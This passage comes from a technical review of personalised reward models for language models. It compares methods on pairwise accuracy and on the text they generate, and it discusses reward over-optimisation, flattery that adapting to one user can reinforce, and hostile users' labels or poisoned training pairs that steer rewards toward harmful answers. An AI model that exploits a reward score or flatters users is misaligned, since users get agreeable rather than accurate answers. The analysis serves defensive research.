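| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

LoRe comes first on both measures, but the order of the other methods changes a great deal. All of them do worse than using no reward model. Rezk and colleagues measure the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the three sizes of answering model, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM.

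The scale of the rewards may be part of the explanation. Doubling every reward leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but doubles the reward's influence on decoding, so an accurate model with small scores could have almost no effect unless the developer tuned $\lambda$ for it. Length also matters, because the score without a reward model is an average over tokens, while the guided scores are sums, which penalise long answers. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 20-token answer gets −20 and a 40-token answer gets −40, and the reward has to make up that difference for the longer answer to score higher.

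The correlations are also imprecise. With only eight methods, a $\tau$ of 0.3 could easily come from two unrelated rankings, but it could also come from two fairly similar ones. On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues describe a complete reversal, in which VPL had the best policy accuracy despite ranking answers less accurately than the pooled model. But VPL led by less than two points with the two smaller answering models and trailed slightly with the two larger ones. The test had one pair from each of 139 users, so two points amount to about three pairs.

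Their third dataset, Pref-LaMP, can be used to test the generated text itself. It pairs the abstracts of researchers' papers with the titles the researchers wrote. The system generates a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter answering model. The last column shows how often each reward model scored the output it guided above unguided output.

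| Method | Pairwise accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Self-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| User's examples in context, random | – | 47.4 | – |
| User's examples in context, retrieved | – | 48.9 | – |

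The pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but this had no effect on the titles. Across all the methods, accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1. Self-judged win rates were no more reliable, since the pooled model scored its own output higher 99.9% of the time for a gain of half a point. A developer who evaluates answers with the same reward model that guided them can therefore mistake exploitation of the score for improvement.

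Pref-LaMP is a strange test of taste, though, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper on a similar topic. A model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing the author's style. This would explain why the pooled model did so well. ROUGE-1 also doesn't measure whether an author would have liked a differently worded title.

Putting the user's examples in context worked best with answering models of 3 billion parameters or more, while guided decoding with LoRe did better with the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models. Rezk and colleagues recommend in-context examples with retrieval for larger models. But the reward models all had 0.5 billion parameters, so only the in-context method had a larger network to process the user's examples. A researcher's earlier titles may also help by supplying technical terms, and examples from another researcher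 in the same field would have been a useful control for this.

These results concern guided decoding, and the study didn't test best-of-N. Pairwise accuracy should be a better guide for best-of-N, because it measures how well a reward model ranks complete answers, and best-of-N relies on that ranking. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that better reward models led to better-aligned answers when one model served everyone. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their personalised benchmark track the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning more closely than scores on earlier benchmarks do. Rezk and colleagues have shown that developers need to test the generated answers directly, but accuracy may still be useful for some methods of generating them.

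### Optimising a score learned from five labels

Choosing the answer with the highest score also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true value of answers to the user has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed. The model's pairwise accuracy is then about 65%, similar to the results on PRISM. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score 3.95 above the mean, but its true value is only 0.79 above the mean. With 100 answers, the figures are 5.61 and 1.12. The user still gets a better answer on average, but most of the increase in score is error.

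With five labels, some of that error is the same for every answer. Suppose the model tracks ten independent features that the user doesn't care about, and the two answers in every pair differ on all of them. There is a 48% chance that the user's five choices will all favor the same side of at least one feature. If that feature is formality, the assistant might become more formal in every reply, even though the user doesn't care about formality.

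The risk grows when the system can produce answers unlike those the user judged. Someone who chose 100-word answers over 300-word ones five times might get a score that rises as answers become shorter, so an empty answer would score highest. Best-of-N limits this problem because it can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. If the language model writes an empty answer once in 10,000 attempts, the best of 16 will be empty at most 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If one answer's reward is $10\beta$ higher than another's, fully optimizing the training objective multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

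*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning can over-optimise a reward until the model repeats nearly identical high-scoring sentences. Guided decoding can also find answers that a reward model scores wrongly, and *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) deliberately uses it to do so. Ensembles help, but according to the literature review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), they still leave blind spots that optimisation can exploit.

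Cai and colleagues argue that personalisation makes the problem worse, because the reward comes from a small and possibly narrow set of choices. They also warn that personalisation may amplify a user's more extreme preferences. The argument is plausible, but they didn't measure either effect.

### Flattery

Many people like answers that agree with them. In pooled data, the preferences of users with opposite opinions partly cancel out, so the reward model learns less bias towards either side. Adapting the model to one user removes this balancing effect. If the user picks the answer that supports their view of a tax policy five times, the labels could reflect a preference for agreement or for good arguments.

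Pairwise accuracy can't reveal flattery as a problem, because a reward model scores higher when it correctly predicts that a user prefers flattering answers. Win rates have the same weakness when people judge answers by how much they like them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of echo chambers, and they left value-laden questions out of their study, asking about topics such as travel instead. Neither they nor Cai and colleagues measured flattery. A direct test would be to adapt a system to two people with opposing opinions, ask both versions the same factual questions, and check whether the facts in their answers differ.

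### Adaptation examples that favour harmful answers

A user can also deliberately choose the harmful answer in every labelled pair. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such examples could steer HyRe towards harmful preferences. They suggest filtering the examples and limiting the kinds of feedback the system accepts.

If all of HyRe's heads score a safe answer above a harmful one, reweighting them can't reverse that order, whatever labels the user gives. With 100 fixed heads, a developer can check in advance whether they all agree on a large collection of dangerous prompts. LoRe has the same limit, but PReF's weights can be negative, so a hostile user's labels could reverse a base function that penalises harm.

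This limit depends on the worst head. On RewardBench's offensive requests, one of HyRe's heads scored the wrong answer higher in every pair. Suppose five of the 100 heads always score harmful answers higher and the other 95 never do. Three hostile labels would give those five heads 51% of the weight, and five labels would give them 89%. A developer should remove such heads before release, though a head may pass the tests and still fail on other prompts. Lee and colleagues point out that the weights and examples are explicit, so a company can log and audit them. A sudden shift towards a head with a known fault would be easy to spot, but few heads are likely to be so easy to interpret. Lee and colleagues didn't test HyRe with hostile labels.

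Fine-tuning has no comparable limit, and there is direct evidence of this. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained Llama-based reward models on 1,000 harmful pairs from one domain, after which they preferred harmful advice in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from other domains. Harmless training data didn't have this effect. The models trained on harmful pairs lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark and still outscored an unmodified Qwen-based reward model, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed the change. Language models were less vulnerable, with Llama favouring the harmful answer in 54% to 71% of pairs after training on the same material, depending on the training method.

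Five hostile labels should do much less damage, but developers have no fixed set of scoring functions to check in advance. Fast weights have a similar weakness, since each hostile pair can push the score further in the same direction. A history in context is easy to log, but it doesn't restrict the scores to an average of tested functions.

The harm also depends on how the system uses the score. If the answering model complies with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time, best-of-16 with a reward model that always prefers compliance raises the rate to about 1.6%. Training on that reward could raise it much further. Cai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe answers. Such a filter would work with any of these methods if the user's labels couldn't change it.
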